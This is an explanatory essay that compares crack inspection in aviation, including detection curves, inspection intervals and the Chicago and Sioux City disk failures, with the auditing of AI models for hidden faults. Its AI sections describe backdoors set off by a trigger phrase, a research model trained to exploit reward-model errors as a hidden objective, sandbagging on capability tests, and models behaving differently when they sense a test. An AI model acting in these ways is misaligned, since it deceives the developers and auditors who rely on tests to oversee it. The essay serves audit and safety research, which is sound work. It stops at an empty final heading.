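# Inspecting AI models for hidden failures: what crack inspection shows about detection reliability, intervals and standards

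## Hidden cracks in metal and hidden failures in models

Non-destructive evaluation (NDE) is the examination of a part for flaws without damaging it. Airlines, railways and power stations depend on it because a metal part can look sound and carry its normal load while a crack grows inside it. An AI model can likewise give answers that look acceptable while containing a fault that nobody has yet seen. Both are latent failures, meaning faults that are already present but that ordinary use or testing does not reveal. The counterpart of a crack inspection is a model audit, in which the developer or outsiders systematically search an AI model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Aircraft engineers have measured how often their inspections miss cracks since the 1970s and use the results to decide when to inspect again, whereas model auditors have only begun to measure how often they miss faults.

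### Fatigue cracks and how inspectors find them

Fatigue is the formation and growth of cracks under repeated loading. A load far too small to break a part at once can, after thousands of repetitions, start a crack where stress concentrates, such as at a scratch, a pore or a speck of foreign material. Each further cycle lengthens the crack slightly, which raises the stress at its tip and makes it grow faster. The part works normally for most of this time, then breaks suddenly when the remaining metal can no longer carry the load.

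A crack that starts at a flaw inside the metal can grow for years under a sound surface. On 28 October 2016 a turbine disk, the heavy wheel that carries an engine's turbine blades, burst in an American Airlines Boeing 767 during its takeoff run at Chicago. One fragment cut through the wing and a fuel line and landed 2,935 feet (about 900 metres) away. All 170 people on board escaped the resulting fire, one with a serious injury. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Uncontained Engine Failure and Subsequent Fire* (2018), the cracks began at an internal anomaly, a region of microscopic oxide particles that had been in the nickel alloy since manufacture, and then grew by one step per flight.

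The airline had inspected that disk in January 2011 by two methods and found nothing. Fluorescent penetrant is a dye that seeps into cracks open to the surface, and eddy current inspection reaches only slightly deeper, so neither could have found these cracks. The NTSB concluded that ultrasound most likely would have found them, given their size by then, although ultrasound in the factory had most likely been unable to detect the anomaly before any crack grew from it. No later maintenance took the disk apart, so nobody checked it for cracks again in the five years and nine months before it burst.

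An ultrasonic inspector places a probe on the part, usually with a layer of gel between them, and sends in sound waves too high-pitched to hear. A crack reflects some of the sound, and the timing and strength of the echo indicate how deep the flaw lies and what kind it may be, according to *Ultrasonic Testing*, a guide from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. Cracks are harder to detect when the part has an awkward shape, the metal scatters sound, or the crack lies at an unfavourable angle to the beam.

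In eddy current inspection, a coil carrying alternating current produces a magnetic field that sets up swirling currents in the metal. A crack disrupts these currents, and the instrument registers the change. The currents are strongest at the surface and fade with depth, according to ASNT's *Electromagnetic Testing (ET)*, and a higher frequency makes the probe more sensitive but reduces the depth it can inspect.

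Eddy current inspection can find very small cracks near the surface. AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary* (NDI, or nondestructive inspection, is another name for NDE) is part of a handbook on US Air Force practice, hosted online by the makers of the AFGROW crack-growth software. It gives the approximate limit for a hand-held eddy current probe as near-surface cracks 0.03 to 0.04 inches long, or about a millimetre. Well-trained inspectors can achieve that on some structures in good conditions. This sensitivity did not help with a disk whose cracks lay deeper.

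### What a language model is, and what a sample of its answers shows

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits text into short pieces called tokens and uses billions of stored numbers, its weights, to calculate how likely each possible next token is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Developers set a model's weights through training. They first have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. They then train it further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict human ratings, and the developers adjust the chatbot's weights to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

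Developers shape a model's behaviour through training instead of writing it as rules. Training acts on outputs, and more than one internal process can produce the same output. A chatbot might give honest answers because training has made it honest in general, or because honest answers scored well in the situations that training covered. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the danger as systems that are "right for the wrong reasons". Both kinds of chatbot would pass the same test, but they might behave differently outside it.

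The number of possible inputs adds to the difficulty. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different twenty-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Evaluators therefore choose prompts by rules of thumb, and their choice influences the result. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and judge tests of inputs and outputs unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets do not cover.

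If testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from real use and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that kind of use is below about 0.3%. A rate just under that limit would still mean almost 3,000 failures in a million prompts. The limit no longer applies if people start to use the model differently, or if the model behaves differently in the test than in use.

### Four kinds of latent failure

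Some model behaviour appears only in certain contexts. The clearest example is a backdoor, which might make a coding assistant add a security hole only when a request contains a particular phrase. A thousand tests without the phrase would not reveal the backdoor. Contexts that nobody designed as triggers, such as an unusual language or a very long conversation, could have a similar effect.

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes behaviour across many situations without being apparent in any one of them. Anthropic's researchers built a model with such an objective. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate, taught a version of Claude that the errors were real, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also went on to exploit errors that this training had left out. All these behaviours had in common was that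 the model had been taught that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective rather than 47 separate habits. To a user, the model would have seemed merely odd. It added chocolate to a sushi recipe and, when asked why, gave a vague answer about depth of flavour. Researchers call such a system a model organism. The plainer term is a planted-fault model, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known fault so that its makers can test audits on it.

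Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. For example, a model that can find serious security flaws in software might answer wrongly when its developer tests that skill, and the developer might then release it with light safeguards. The outputs look acceptable because they don't show the skill, and asking more questions of the same sort only reinforces the developer's mistake. Casper and colleagues recommend fine-tuning, a short course of additional training, to search for harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use.

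A failure may also be too rare to appear in the test sample. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in every 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, because (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>1,000</sup> is roughly 0.905. At 100,000 answers a day, the chatbot would recommend about ten dangerous doses daily.

These categories overlap. For example, a backdoor whose trigger phrase appears once in a million requests looks like a rare failure to anyone who samples requests at random. They are still worth separating because they call for different searches. A large enough sample will eventually include a rare failure, but it may never expose sandbagging or a hidden objective. Similarly, a more careful eddy current inspection in 2011 would not have found the cracks inside the Chicago disk.

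### Black-box tools, white-box tools and "internal audit"

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or alter its internal workings, meaning its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text), or both. Casper and colleagues also describe partial, "grey-box" access, and they treat "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests, as a separate category. They argue that white-box access lets auditors search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures and obtain stronger evidence of what a model knows and can do.

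In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the European Union's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It has some force against access to source code alone, since a language model's code contains little information about behaviour that resides in the weights, but it is much weaker against access to the weights themselves. Even with that access, a white-box auditor faces billions of numbers and must often work out what the sign of a fault would be, whereas an ultrasonic inspector already knows roughly what the echo of a crack looks like.

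The phrase "internal audit" has two senses. It can mean an examination of a model's internal workings, which is white-box work, or, in ordinary business usage, a company's own audit function, the staff who check whether the company's controls work and report to its leadership. Either can exist without the other, since a company's audit staff may read only test summaries and an outside team may have full access to the weights. Casper and colleagues reported that in early 2024 developers carried out most evaluations of proprietary models in-house and disclosed methods and results selectively, while the outside auditors they invited worked mainly with black-box access. A reader therefore needs to know both what tools an audit used and how independent it was.

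### Damage tolerance and the flaw that an inspection could have missed

Aircraft engineers once relied heavily on the "safe-life" approach, in which they estimated how long a part would last before fatigue cracked it and retired it before then. When the US Air Force reviewed its structural failures, it found that this approach did not protect designs that could not tolerate a defect from manufacture or service. According to AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, the Air Force turned to damage tolerance in the early 1970s, designing and inspecting structures on the assumption that they already contained flaws.

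Engineers who follow this approach assume a crack at every critical location and show that it will not reach a dangerous length before the next inspection. After a clean inspection, they reset the assumed crack to the largest size the inspection could have missed, rather than to zero, as AFGROW's *Damage Size Characterizations* describes. They then calculate the next period of service from that size. Assuming too small a crack is unsafe, while assuming too large a one grounds aircraft for needless inspections.

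The size of the largest flaw inspectors could have missed therefore matters more than what they found. AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks* observes that every method finds some small cracks some of the time, but that safety depends on the largest crack left in the structure. Inspectors may find one crack and miss another of the same size, so engineers use a probability of detection (POD) curve, which plots the chance that a given inspection finds a flaw against the flaw's size. For spacecraft, NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes* (2022) similarly describes the standard flaw size as the largest flaw that most qualified inspectors may miss with a given method.

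The 2011 inspection at American Airlines found no anomalies, which was accurate to the depth the two methods could reach. Below that depth they could have missed a crack of almost any size, so the clean result gave no grounds for confidence about the interior of the disk. In September 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed requiring ultrasonic inspection of the corresponding disks in that engine family, and teams from the Aerospace Industries Association later worked with the FAA on subsurface inspection of engines in service.

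A model audit that finds no hidden objective raises the same question. The result is informative only to the extent that someone knows how often those auditors, with those tools and that much time, find a hidden objective when there is one.

Three differences limit the comparison, and later sections examine evidence on how much each matters. One is that cracks have a measurable size, but there is no agreed way to measure the size of a fault in a model. An auditor could measure how often the fault appears, how much harm it does or how narrow its context is, and these scales may rank the same faults in different orders. Even in metal, size alone does not determine whether inspectors find a crack. AFGROW lists other influences, including the inspector's ability and attitude, the shape of the part, the surroundings and the crack's orientation. Engineers still use size as their single scale and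 accept the uncertainty from ignoring the rest.

A crack's growth in each load cycle also depends in a known way on its length and the load, so engineers can estimate how long it will take to become dangerous. Models have no obvious equivalent of a flight cycle to count, because their weights normally stay fixed between updates and a fault in them does not grow with use. The fault may change abruptly when the developer retrains the model, or become dangerous when a user connects the model to new tools.

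Finally, a crack reflects sound the same way in a trial of inspectors as in an airline's hangar. A model, however, may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and answer differently as a result. A detection rate measured in a trial could then be wrong for a real audit. It could also be consistently too high or consistently too low, and a larger trial would not correct that.

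## How the reliability of a crack inspection is measured

To measure an inspection's reliability, engineers give inspectors parts whose cracks they have already measured and count how many the inspectors find. They call this a demonstration, or a POD study, after the probability of detection (POD) curve it produces. The usual guide is the US Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A, *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). A group from the Air Force, the University of Dayton Research Institute and several engine makers drafted its first edition in the mid-1980s. According to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, a page by the handbook's main author, Charles Annis, the draft had been the world's working standard for more than a decade when the Air Force published it in 1999.

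### Specimens, inspectors and the trial

Engineers first make specimens that match the real part in shape, alloy and surface finish. To produce a fatigue crack, they cut a small starter notch, load the specimen repeatedly until a crack grows from the notch, and then machine the notch away. They measure the length of each crack under a microscope while pulling the specimen to hold the crack open, and they break some specimens apart to check the depth. A plain notch or drilled hole is cheaper to make but may not produce the same signal as a real crack.

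The specimens also need places with no crack. The Department of Defense recommends at least three times as many uncracked sites as cracked ones, both to stop inspectors from guessing and to measure how often they report a crack that isn't there. A site can be a single bolt hole, so one specimen may contain several, but knowing whether one site is cracked must not help the inspector judge another.

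Inspectors then examine every site without knowing which ones have cracks. The organisers choose the inspectors at random from everyone eligible to do the job, because a trial of the best inspector alone would show only what that person can do. The inspectors work in their usual setting and follow the normal procedure, with no special adjustments to raise the score. The organisers also vary whatever would vary in service, such as the individual probe and the calibration, and prevent the inspectors from becoming familiar with the specimens. The aim, according to AFGROW, is to mimic the real inspection as closely as possible.

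At a cracked site, the inspector either reports the crack (a hit) or doesn't (a miss). At an uncracked site, the inspector either reports a crack that isn't there (a false call) or correctly passes the site. The probability of detection (POD) is the share of cracked sites that are hits, and the false-call rate is the share of uncracked sites that are false calls.

Early studies calculated a single probability of detection (POD) for all the cracks together, which hid the effect of size. Sorting the cracks into size groups helped, but left only a few in each group. Analysts now assume that POD changes smoothly with crack size and fit a curve to all the results at once. This works only if size is measured in a way that makes flaws of equal size produce similar responses. Corrosion has no definite shape, so the method doesn't work for it unless someone finds a suitable way to measure its size.

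### From signal strength to a detection curve

Some instruments give a number, such as the voltage from an eddy current probe. The handbooks write *a* for the true size of the crack and *â* ("a-hat") for the signal. Bigger cracks generally give stronger signals, but two cracks of the same length can give different ones, and so can the same crack on two occasions. In many studies the points scatter around a straight line when analysts plot the logarithm of the signal against the logarithm of the size:

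ln *â* = B<sub>0</sub> + B<sub>1</sub> ln *a* + δ

B<sub>0</sub> sets the general level of the signal, and B<sub>1</sub> sets how steeply it rises with crack size. The error term δ covers everything else that makes signals differ, and it follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ<sub>δ</sub>.

The inspector reports a crack whenever the signal exceeds a decision threshold, *â*<sub>dec</sub>. The POD for a given size is therefore the share of signals from cracks of that size that lie above the threshold:

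POD(*a*) = Φ[(ln *a* − μ)/σ], where μ = (ln *â*<sub>dec</sub> − B<sub>0</sub>)/B<sub>1</sub> and σ = σ<sub>δ</sub>/B<sub>1</sub>

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. The inspection finds half of the cracks whose log size is μ, and a smaller σ makes the curve steeper. In AFGROW's example of an automated eddy current system for engine parts, a threshold of 165 units gives a 90% chance of finding a crack 0.013 inches (0.33 mm) deep.

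The formula is valid only if the line is straight and the scatter is normal and equally wide at every crack size. If the data don't meet these assumptions, analysts can try the plain signal instead of its logarithm, as the Department of Defense does in its worked example, or limit the analysis to a range of sizes where they do. Analysts also have to treat separately the signals that are too weak to distinguish from background and those that exceed the instrument's maximum. The software may draw a wrong curve without failing when the assumptions don't hold.

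### Thresholds and false calls

Metal without cracks also produces signals. Its grain reflects some ultrasound, and a harmless scratch can disturb an eddy current. Engineers call these signals noise. *A Technology Assessment of Probability of Detection (POD) for Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (2001), a review from the Nondestructive Testing Information Analysis Center (NTIAC), explains that as flaws get smaller, their signals begin to overlap with the noise, and no threshold can then separate the two completely. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws but also produces more false calls from noise.

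An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the median signal is 100 units from a 1 mm crack and 40 units from an uncracked site. The signal is proportional to crack length, so B<sub>1</sub> is 1, and σ<sub>δ</sub> is 0.5 for both cracked and uncracked sites.

| Threshold (units) | 1 mm cracks found | 2 mm cracks found | Uncracked sites reported as cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8% | 50% | 0.06% |
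| 150 | 21% | 72% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% | 3.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 200 to 100 nearly doubles the share of 2 mm cracks found, but it also produces about fifty times as many false calls. On disks with 100 sound bolt holes, the inspector would go from making an occasional false call to making about three per disk.

A detection rate means little without the false-call rate at the same threshold. In one example in the Department of Defense's handbook, about 7% of the noise exceeds the threshold, which the handbook describes as too much for a useful inspection. A smaller sample of the same data had given an estimate of 11%. Some advanced eddy current systems did better in an FAA trial on riveted aircraft skin, reliably detecting cracks of 0.040 inches (about a millimetre) with a false-call rate below 1%.

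How much false calls matter depends partly on how rare flaws are. The Department of Defense gives the example of 10,000 parts, 30 of them defective, and an inspection that finds 90% of defects and makes false calls on 10% of sound parts. The inspection would reject 1,024 parts, but only 27 of them, less than 3%, would be defective. Of the parts it passed, 99.97% would be sound. Tossing a coin to decide which parts to pass would give about 99.7%, because nearly all parts are sound to begin with, even though it would let through about 15 defective parts instead of 3. A high percentage of sound parts among those passed is therefore weak evidence that an inspection works.

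Some users can tolerate many false calls. NTIAC points out that a sensitive but unselective inspection can serve as a first screen if a cheap second method can separate real cracks from false calls among the flagged parts. The threshold has to be higher where a false call means scrapping an expensive disk.

Measuring a low false-call rate takes many uncracked sites. If inspectors make no false calls at 150 such sites, the true rate could still be as high as 2% at 95% confidence. The Department of Defense asks for at least 100 sites when the rate must be below 1%, but making no false calls at 100 sites only shows that the rate is below about 3%.

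Other fields often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots detections against false calls as the threshold changes. The Department of Defense advises against using ROC curves for crack inspection because they don't show flaw size. An inspection has a different ROC curve for every crack size.

### Fitting a curve to hits and misses

Many inspections give only a yes or a no. An inspector looking for glowing dye, for example, either reports a crack or doesn't. For such data analysts usually work with the odds of detection, which are the chance of a hit divided by the chance of a miss. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds model makes the logarithm of the odds a straight line:

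ln[POD/(1 − POD)] = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> ln *a*

Suppose an inspection finds half of all 1 mm cracks and 90% of 2 mm cracks. At 1 mm the odds of detection are even and ln *a* is zero, so β<sub>0</sub> is zero. At 2 mm the odds are 9 to 1, so β<sub>1</sub> is ln 9/ln 2, or about 3.17. Each doubling in length multiplies the odds by nine, so the odds at 0.5 mm are 1 to 9, a 10% chance of detection. At 3 mm they are about 32 to 1, a 97% chance.

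In a real study, nobody knows β<sub>0</sub> and β<sub>1</sub> in advance. Analysts choose the values that make the observed results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For each candidate curve, they multiply together the POD of every crack the inspectors found and (1 − POD) for every crack they missed. Suppose inspectors missed a 0.5 mm crack and found one of 1 mm and one of 2 mm. Under the curve above, the probability of these results is (1 − 0.1) × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.41. If the curve had the same slope but gave a 50% chance of detection at 2 mm, the probability would be about 0.05, so the original curve fits the results much better.

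Three cracks would not be enough to determine a curve, however. The detected cracks are all larger than the missed one, so making the curve steeper between 0.5 and 1 mm always improves the fit, and the calculation never converges. AFGROW notes that analysts need some overlap, where inspectors miss some cracks that are larger than others they find.

The choice of formula also affects the result. AFGROW reports that the log-odds curve and the S-shaped curve from the signal method never differ by more than about 0.02 when they have the same location and steepness. Using crack size instead of its logarithm can matter more. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, this choice changes a90/95 from 0.211 to 0.197 inches. The handbook warns analysts against trying different formulas to get the smallest result.

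Both formulas assume that POD falls to zero for tiny cracks and approaches 100% for large ones. Noise can break the first assumption, because some apparent hits on tiny cracks are false calls that happened to land in the right place. These hits flatten the fitted curve and lower it at larger sizes. The Department of Defense describes inspectors who missed none of the 12 flaws larger than about 0.15 inches, but whose results implied that they needed a crack of more than an inch for a 90% chance of detection.

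### What a90/95 means

The crack size at which the fitted curve reaches 90% is called a90, and in the worked example it is 2 mm. This is an estimate, and a study with different cracks or inspectors would give a somewhat different value. About half the time the estimate will be too small, which is dangerous because it makes the inspection look more reliable than it is.

Analysts therefore add a margin. They take all the curves that fit the results nearly as well as the best one and, at each crack size, use the lowest POD among them. The size at which this lower bound reaches 90% is a90/95. If engineers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the a90/95 values would be larger than the true a90.

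The a90/95 can be much larger than the smallest crack an inspector has found. In the worked example, an inspector has a 10% chance of finding a 0.5 mm crack. If the trial includes ten such cracks, the inspector has a 65% chance of finding at least one. A supplier could then truthfully report that the inspection had detected a 0.5 mm crack, even though it misses nine out of ten on average and its a90/95 would be above 2 mm.

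When engineers decide what size of crack to assume after a clean inspection, they treat a90/95 as the largest crack the inspection could have missed, although it can miss larger ones. At that size, up to one crack in ten may be missed, and there is a 5% risk that the study was too optimistic and the real share is higher. The 90% and 95% levels are a convention, and AFGROW describes a90/95 as the de facto standard, intended to be conservative.

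The margin covers only the kinds of variation the analyst has allowed for. The Department of Defense shows this with real results from inspections of four different disks. When analysts pooled the results as if they came from one inspection, a90/95 was 0.132 inches. But the four curves were far apart, and the pooled average matched none of them. Once the analysts allowed for these differences, a90/95 rose to 0.788 inches, about six times as large. The smaller figure described how precisely they knew the average of the four inspections, but an airline about to carry out a fifth inspection needs to know how far it could fall from that average.

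### The 29-of-29 rule

A quicker test needs no curve. Engineers choose one crack size, make a number of cracks of that size and ask inspectors to find them all. If the true POD is 90%, the chance of finding all *n* cracks is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 5.2% for 28 cracks and 4.7% for 29. The chance is lower if the POD is below 90%, so finding all 29 shows a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

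An inspection can still pass with one miss if the test includes 46 cracks, or with two misses if it includes 61. AFGROW reports that NASA has used this fixed-size method to qualify its vendors, while the Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve.

AFGROW lists several objections to the rule. The rule covers only one crack size, so it can't show how sharply detection falls off for smaller cracks. It also doesn't distinguish well between good and adequate inspections. An inspection with a true POD of 97.6% has an even chance of passing, and one with a POD of 99.5% still fails about one time in seven. An inspection that never missed a crack of that size would get the same 90/95 rating as one that barely qualified.

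After a single miss, engineers need at least 17 more cracks, which they may not have if they planned for 29. If they first try for 29 out of 29 and, after one miss, add 17 cracks and accept 45 out of 46, they also give the inspection a second chance to pass. An inspection with a true POD of exactly 90% would then pass about 7% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed at 95% confidence. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the number of cracks and the permitted misses before the trial begins.

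### How many cracks a study needs

The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 cracks for hit-or-miss results and at least 40 when the instrument records a signal. A signal provides more information because it shows whether a crack was easy to detect or barely crossed the threshold. Having more inspectors examine the same cracks shows how consistent they are, but it isn't a substitute for testing more cracks.

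The figure of 60 was based on experience until Annis and Gandossi (2012) tested it by simulation in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection*. They assumed a true curve, generated random hits and misses from it, and fitted new curves to the results. With 31 cracks, about 0.4% of the simulated studies produced data that the software could not handle. They expected this to happen much more often in practice, because they had centred their crack sizes perfectly on the true curve, whereas people running a real study can only guess where the curve is. With small samples, analysts can also get a curve that slopes downwards, which would mean that larger cracks are harder to find.

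Small samples also widen the margin between a90 and a90/95. Annis and Gandossi calculated the expected margin for different numbers of cracks, with a true a90 of 0.264 in arbitrary units.

| Cracks in the study | Expected a90/95 | Excess over the true a90 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.350 | 33% |
| 60 | 0.314 | 19% |
| 90 | 0.302 | 14% |
| 120 | 0.295 | 12% |
| 180 | 0.288 | 9% |

An engineer who tests an inspection on only 30 cracks would have to assume it could miss larger cracks than an engineer who tests an equally good inspection on 90. Annis and Gandossi judge that the improvement from using more than about 90 cracks is often not worth the cost.

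The sizes of the cracks matter as much as their number. Inspectors nearly always find very large cracks and nearly always miss very small ones, so including them adds little information about where the curve rises. Annis and Gandossi recommend sizes that cover the range from about 3% to 97% POD. When they made all 60 cracks smaller than the size that inspectors find half the time, the expected a90/95 rose to 0.392, worse than with 30 cracks of well-chosen sizes. A good study therefore includes plenty of misses. The Department of Defense describes an experiment designed to miss about a third of its targets.

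These simulations test the 60-crack rule only under favourable conditions. The data came from a curve with the same formula that the analysts then fitted, and the simulated inspectors' performance did not vary from day to day. Real studies may need more cracks to reach the same precision.

### From the trial to the hangar

A trial that follows all of this advice can still overstate how reliably inspectors find cracks in ordinary work. Its inspectors know that they are being tested and that some of the sites are cracked. A trial might also have three uncracked sites for each cracked one, whereas an inspector in an overhaul shop may examine a great many sound parts for each cracked one. These differences probably affect how carefully people look.

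The US Air Force tested inspections at its own facilities in a programme nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel". According to Singh (2014), in *NDE reliability and probability of detection (POD) evolution and paradigm shift*, the programme ran from 1974 to 1978 with the Lockheed-Georgia Company as the contractor, and was among the studies that led to later work on POD. AFGROW says it showed that inspections needed to be more reliable. Figures from this period are hard to compare with modern ones because the statistical methods were still changing, a warning AFGROW gives about the a90/95 values in a 1974 compilation.

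Accidents have shown that inspectors can miss large cracks. On 19 July 1989, the fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, broke apart in flight. The failure disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls, and the aircraft crashed as the crew tried to land at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died, according to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*.

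A fatigue crack had grown in the disk from an undetected metallurgical defect. United had inspected the disk in April 1988, fifteen months before the accident. The investigation's findings, available in the FAA's *UAL findings* (2022), conclude that the crack was already about half an inch (13 mm) long at the surface by then and was detectable. They also state that United's records showed that maintenance and inspection followed the FAA-approved programme. The NTSB gave the probable cause as inadequate consideration of human factors limitations in the inspection and quality control procedures at United's engine overhaul facility.

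Seven years later, in 1996, the front fan hub of an engine on a Delta Air Lines aircraft broke during takeoff, and debris entered the cabin and killed two passengers. The NTSB concluded that the accident happened because Delta's fluorescent penetrant inspection had missed a fatigue crack that, as in the earlier accident, was detectable.

Neither accident gives a detection rate, because airlines inspect so many disks that even an excellent inspection will eventually miss a large crack. But the accidents do show a weakness in the usual formulas. Extended to half an inch, the worked example's curve gives a 99.97% chance of detection, because the log-odds formula lets POD climb towards 100% as cracks grow. The formula doesn't account for inspectors who are tired, get interrupted or fail to look at part of the surface, and who can then miss a large crack as easily as a small one.

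Engineers can set a ceiling on POD to allow for human error. Annis and Gandossi cite estimates from other industries of 99.5% for ultrasonic inspection of a nuclear pressure vessel and 99.9% for radiography. A ceiling is hard to measure in a trial. At 99.5%, inspectors would miss one large crack in 200 on average, so a study with 60 cracks of mixed sizes would probably include no such miss.

Engineers can also estimate reliability from maintenance records. Heida and Grooteman's *Airframe Inspection Reliability Using Field Inspection Data* describes how the Royal Netherlands Air Force could do this for its F-16 fighters, using the number of cracks found at each inspection point, the length of the largest one and data on crack growth. If engineers know how fast a crack grows, they can calculate how long it was when an earlier inspection missed it, and count that inspection as a miss at that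 length. The data come from inspectors' routine work, but the estimate depends on the growth calculation being right and leaves out any crack that nobody has found yet.

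## How the interval between crack inspections is set

To schedule the next inspection, engineers assume that the last inspection missed a crack, usually of size a90/95. They calculate how long this crack would take to grow to its critical size, at which the part could fail under the highest load it must withstand. They then schedule the next inspection after a fraction of that time, often half.

### The rule in official guidance

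The U.S. Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012) sets the fraction at half. For the first inspection, engineers start instead from the flaw they assume the part had when new. For parts that inspectors can't reach, or that would fail from a crack too small to detect, another U.S. Air Force bulletin requires a crack growth life of at least two design lifetimes.

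The FAA's *AC 91-82A* (2011), an advisory circular on fatigue problems found in service, sets the inspection interval by dividing the time a crack takes to grow from detectable to critical by a safety factor of at least 2.0. This gives inspectors at least two opportunities to find the crack before it becomes critical. A manufacturer can use a simple analysis with cautious assumptions, or a more detailed one to justify a longer interval. According to AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, the margin is also meant to cover uncertainties about growth in service that analysis and laboratory tests may not capture.

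14 CFR 25.571, the US regulation on damage tolerance in large airliners, requires manufacturers to establish inspections or other measures that prevent catastrophic failure. The FAA's guidance on it, *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), explains how to time the first inspection but gives no formula for repeat intervals. A working group of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC, 2023) considered adding a reference to the circular that gives one. Seven members, including four airlines, supported the idea, but Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier, Dassault and Embraer opposed it, and the group reached no agreement. The opponents argued that repeat intervals were outside the group's task and that manufacturers did not need more guidance. The FAA's published factor of two therefore doesn't apply directly to the certification of new airliners.

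The rule changes when a part has a backup. Suppose two metal straps share a load and either could carry it alone. The FAA lets engineers take the time a detectable crack needs to break the first strap, add the time the second would then survive, and set the inspection interval at half the total. That interval is valid only for a limited period, because the second strap is ageing too and has less life left the later the first one breaks.

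### The Paris law and a worked case

To calculate growth, engineers often use the Paris law, named after the engineer Paul Paris:

da/dN = C(ΔK)<sup>m</sup>, where ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

Here *a* is the crack length and N is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the growth per cycle. Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, and Y corrects for the shape of the part and the crack. These two and the crack length determine ΔK, the stress intensity range, which measures how severely each cycle strains the metal at the crack's tip. C and m are constants that engineers measure by growing cracks in samples of the alloy.

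Take a part with m = 3, C = 10<sup>−11</sup> (for lengths in metres and ΔK in MPa√m), Δσ = 100 MPa, Y = 1 and a critical crack size of 20 mm. At 2 mm, ΔK is about 7.9 MPa√m and the crack grows by 5 millionths of a millimetre per cycle. At 20 mm it grows about 32 times as fast. Adding up the growth from a starting size a<sub>0</sub> to a critical size a<sub>c</sub> gives, for m = 3:

N = 2/[C(YΔσ√π)<sup>3</sup>] × (1/√a<sub>0</sub> − 1/√a<sub>c</sub>)

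The first factor is about 35,920 and the bracket is 22.36 − 7.07, so a crack takes about 549,000 cycles to grow from 2 mm to 20 mm. Half of that is about 275,000 cycles, so if each flight puts ten such cycles on the part, the airline has to inspect it every 27,500 flights.

The two opportunities are not equally good. A crack just under 2 mm long at one inspection would be only 4.6 mm at the next, but 20 mm at the one after that, when the part is about to fail. If the crack instead reached 2 mm midway between inspections, inspectors would have one chance to find it at 2.9 mm and another at 8.4 mm.

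The interval depends heavily on what inspectors can find:

| Smallest crack found reliably | Cycles to reach 20 mm | Interval at half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 882,000 | 441,000 |
| 2 mm | 549,000 | 275,000 |
| 4 mm | 314,000 | 157,000 |
| 8 mm | 148,000 | 74,000 |

An airline can therefore choose between a sensitive inspection at long intervals and a cruder one more often. Making the part tougher lengthens the interval much less than making the inspection more sensitive. If the critical size were 40 mm instead of 20 mm, a 2 mm crack would take 624,000 cycles to reach it, only 14% longer, because cracks grow quickly once they pass 20 mm.

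The size of the detection trial also affects the interval. If the true a90 is 2 mm, the margins that Annis and Gandossi calculated give an interval of about 222,000 cycles after a trial with 30 cracks and 248,000 after one with 90. An airline with the larger trial can therefore wait 12% longer between inspections, although the inspection is equally good in both cases.

The first interval is often longer than the ones that follow. In an example where the largest flaw likely to remain from manufacture is 1 mm, the first inspection is due after 441,000 cycles. If inspectors can reliably find only cracks of 2 mm or more once the part is in service, the next interval is 275,000 cycles. The U.S. Air Force describes a longer first interval as typical of most structural details.

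Because m is 3, the growth rate rises with the cube of the stress range. A stress range 26% higher than expected therefore doubles the growth rate and cuts the growth time to 275,000 cycles, the same as the interval. Inspectors would then be sure of only one chance to find the crack, instead of two. The factor of two cannot fully protect against both a missed crack and a serious error in the loads. For this reason, the U.S. Air Force tracks how each aircraft is flown and adjusts its inspections to match.

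The Paris law works best at moderate growth rates. When a crack grows very slowly, the metal's grain structure has more influence on its growth, and close to failure the crack grows faster than the law predicts. A single unusually high load can also slow growth temporarily. Engineers have more elaborate equations for these effects, but using them still requires good data on the alloy and the loads.

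### Setting the interval from a tolerated risk

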